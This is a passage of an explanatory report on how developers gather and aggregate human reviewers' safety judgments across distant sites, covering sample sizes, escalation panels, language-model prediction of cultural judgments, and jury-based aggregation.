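The simulation generated data largely according to NUTMEG's own assumptions about how reviewers behave, so NUTMEG should perform worse on real data. It also requires each reviewer's group as input. Using sites as the groups would preserve the effects of a site's outdated guideline along with those of its values.

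### How many reviewers should judge each item?

A developer who wants to compare two sites' average flagging rates needs only one judgment per site on each item, provided that many different people supply the judgments. Learning what most people at a site think about one borderline item takes far more judgments, as the earlier comparison of panels of five and 101 showed.

Many developers use reviewers' judgments to decide which of two AI models is better, and Google researchers and academics at the Rochester Institute of Technology have studied how many judgments that takes. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) concluded that even five to ten judgments per item are too few for many common measures. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that, for every dataset tested, 1,000 judgments in total could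 be enough on at least one measure. The smallest sufficient total nearly always involved more than ten people judging each item.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. Its rankings were more stable with one judgment per document than with two judgments on half as many documents, so it recommends spending the budget on more items. The two conclusions conflict partly because the right choice depends on what is being measured. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) explain that extra items help most when testing whether a model matches the majority verdict, but that extra reviewers are needed to learn the range of opinion.

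These earlier simulations treated judgments on different items as unrelated, although in practice the same people judge many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They drew items and reviewers at random from real datasets and simulated two models, one that matched the human ratings and one with 30% of its answers changed at random. They then looked for the smallest number of judgments needed to reliably identify the better model.

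One of their comparisons resembles work divided between distant pools, because the dataset's social media comments came in batches of 20, each with a different set of reviewers. The table shows the smallest sufficient budget when the simulation ignored the batches and when it accounted for them.

| How the models were scored | Judgments needed, batches ignored | Judgments needed, batches counted | Reviewers per item |
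|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the majority label | 500 | 2,500 | 1, then 1 |
| Average distance from the reviewers' labels | 500 | 1,000 | 9, then 20 |
| Difference between the full ranges of labels (Jensen-Shannon distance) | 500 | 1,000 | 10, then 10 |

Using separate sets of reviewers raised the required budget of judgments two- to fivefold, because each set's habits affect the results. These multiples are rough, since the researchers tried only nine budget sizes, with none between 1,000 and 2,500. The figures for 10 and 20 reviewers also come from reusing the judgments of the five people who actually rated each comment. Still, a developer that splits its test items between sites should expect to need more judgments than a standard calculation gives, and should record who made each one.

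### Adjudicating the items that split reviewers

Giving every item to a large panel is too expensive for everyday review, so many operations have one person decide each item and escalate difficult cases. This fails when a reviewer confidently applies the wrong standard, because they don't notice that the case is difficult and so don't escalate it.

Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built *Venire*, a system that uses past decisions to predict how each moderator of a Reddit community would vote on a new post. It recommends a panel when the predicted votes are split. Moderators cannot see the existing votes until they have cast their own. In two earlier studies, Reddit moderators disagreed with one another on 13% and 23% of comments.

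In simulations on a large set of toxicity ratings, sending a third of the cases to panels made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. With panels of three, this required about 167 judgments per 100 cases instead of 300. On a smaller dataset, where paid reviewers applied a real community's rule, 60% of cases had to go to a panel for the same effect, or 220 judgments per 100 cases. In both datasets, using the model to choose cases worked better than choosing them at random.

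A panel can settle a case and still get it wrong. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) found that majority votes captured reviewers' opinions well when a post was clearly sexist, but warns that they tend to disregard minority views. This matters for escalation because the cases sent to a panel are mostly the unclear ones.

### Can AI models replace the reviewers?

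Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models could predict how reviewers from each of the four cultural quadrants would judge an item. They trained two small models on reviewers' labels and gave instructions to two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall, the two measures that platforms report for their filters:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

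F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. A model that calls everything unsafe has perfect recall, so F1 also has to be compared with the score from that trivial strategy. On two datasets the models did better than the strategy. On *D3CODE*, the only one of the three datasets with all four quadrants, they did not consistently do better, and for two of the quadrants they did no better or worse.

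Many of the quadrants' verdicts were based on only a few votes, so even a perfect model of each culture would have mispredicted some of them. The four models were also small, and much stronger ones now exist.

More recent results are not much better, though they don't cover the strongest models either. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (October 2026) tested two AI moderators, Jev and Laya, on the rules of large Reddit communities. Half of the test cases broke no rule, so a moderator that never found a violation would have scored 50%. With similar past decisions to guide it, a compact version of Jev chose the right outcome 58.3% of the time. Laya scored 47.3%. Past decisions improved Jev's results by 5 to 22 percentage points across three tests that gave it the full list of rules, but they helped Laya much less. Parrish and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI judges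 agreed poorly with people on culturally specific questions, especially in languages with little training data. They also cite a study of hateful memes in which models matched American reviewers most closely.

Saakyan and colleagues found a more modest use for language models in choosing which items people from several cultures should judge. They trained models to separate 485 *D3CODE* comments that only one quadrant would call unsafe from 485 that every quadrant called safe. The better model had an F1 of 0.72.

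That is a small improvement on the 0.67 that a model would get by labeling every comment sensitive. Half the comments in this test were sensitive, a far higher share than in real material. Suppose the model's precision and recall were both 0.72 in the test, and that 110 of 1,000 new comments were sensitive and the rest unanimously safe. The model would select about 328 comments, including 79 of the sensitive ones, while a random 328 would include about 36. It would therefore find roughly twice as many sensitive comments for the same amount of reviewing but still miss 31, so a developer should also send some randomly chosen items to every region.

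### One standard or several?

The first argument for a single standard is equal treatment. Without one, a person can lose a post that someone else would keep, only because reviewers at a stricter site handled it. Koshy and colleagues cite research in which users felt unfairly targeted when they saw similar posts left up, and they add that inconsistent enforcement makes a community's norms harder to learn. A written standard also makes somebody answerable. Röttger and colleagues point out that people can read, challenge and disagree with a prescriptive guideline. They can't do this when the standard is an unrecorded mix of several sites' habits.

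Those who want to keep local differences can reply that the same words can describe something acceptable in one place and unacceptable in another. Parrish and colleagues give the example of packing an e-cigarette for a trip, which is unremarkable in most countries but illegal in Singapore, Taiwan and India. Giving every traveller the same answer would get some of them into trouble. Röttger and colleagues also warn that a single standard may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing it.

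Local reviewers know things that a distant rule-writer doesn't, and people may accept rules more readily from those who live under similar conditions. Averaging reviewers' judgments can also erase harms that only one group perceives, such as those in the culturally sensitive items that Saakyan and colleagues counted.

Much of the local knowledge could go into a uniform rule, however. A ban on slurs can apply everywhere while the list of slurs varies by dialect. The argument from legitimacy is also weaker for hired reviewers than for citizens, because a contractor chose them without consulting the public. And protecting minorities can require overruling a local majority. One comment in Saakyan and colleagues' data praised Uganda for "fighting back against violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 reviewers from countries with secular and self-expression values called it hateful, compared with 1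 of 5 from countries with secular and survival values. Five people are too few to represent those countries, but if their verdict did reflect local opinion, respecting it would mean leaving the comment up where gay people may have the fewest other protections.

### Matching the arrangement to the question

A single global rule suits factual questions, such as whether a reply gives the right dose of a medicine. Reviewers who disagree about the dose cannot all be right, so the developer should find out who is mistaken and correct them. A single rule also suits the most serious harms, on which the countries in Jiang and colleagues' survey largely agreed.

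Regional rules suit questions whose correct answer depends on the place, as in the e-cigarette example. They can also suit questions of value if most of the people affected live in the region and had some say in the rule. They work badly for conversations that cross borders, and they treat everyone in a country as if they held the same view.

Where people who share a service have lasting differences of value, a developer can model each reviewer and choose openly how much each group counts. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed a method for this:

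1. A model learns to predict how each individual reviewer in a dataset would label a new comment.
2. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, divided evenly among four ethnic groups.
3. The system repeatedly draws reviewers who fit the description, predicts their labels and combines the results into a verdict.

The system can also show the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for toxic comments, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset. A developer with distant sites could give each one a fixed number of jury seats, so that hiring more people at one site would not change the standard.

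The jurors' votes are still predictions. On a five-point scale, they differed from the real reviewers' labels by an average of 0.62 points, which is better than a conventional model's 1.05 but enough to change a close verdict. The method can't include people missing from the dataset, and someone has to justify how the jury seats are allocated. It also doesn't suit factual questions, because a well-balanced jury can be wrong about a fact such as the correct dose.

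Before escalating a dispute, the developer can show both sides the relevant fact and the exact wording of the rule and ask them to judge again, which should clear up many of the mistakes. If they still disagree, the developer should send a factual dispute to someone with the missing knowledge, such as a doctor or a speaker of the dialect, and a dispute over values to a panel whose membership it has chosen deliberately and made public.

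Many items raise questions of both accuracy and appropriateness. If two sites disagree about a chatbot's advice on contraception to a 15-year-old, one may have spotted a medical error while the other objects to discussing the subject with someone that age. A single "unsafe" label doesn't show which objection a reviewer had. If the form asks separately whether the advice is accurate and whether it is appropriate, the developer can correct wrong answers about accuracy at every site and decide openly whose view of appropriateness should apply.
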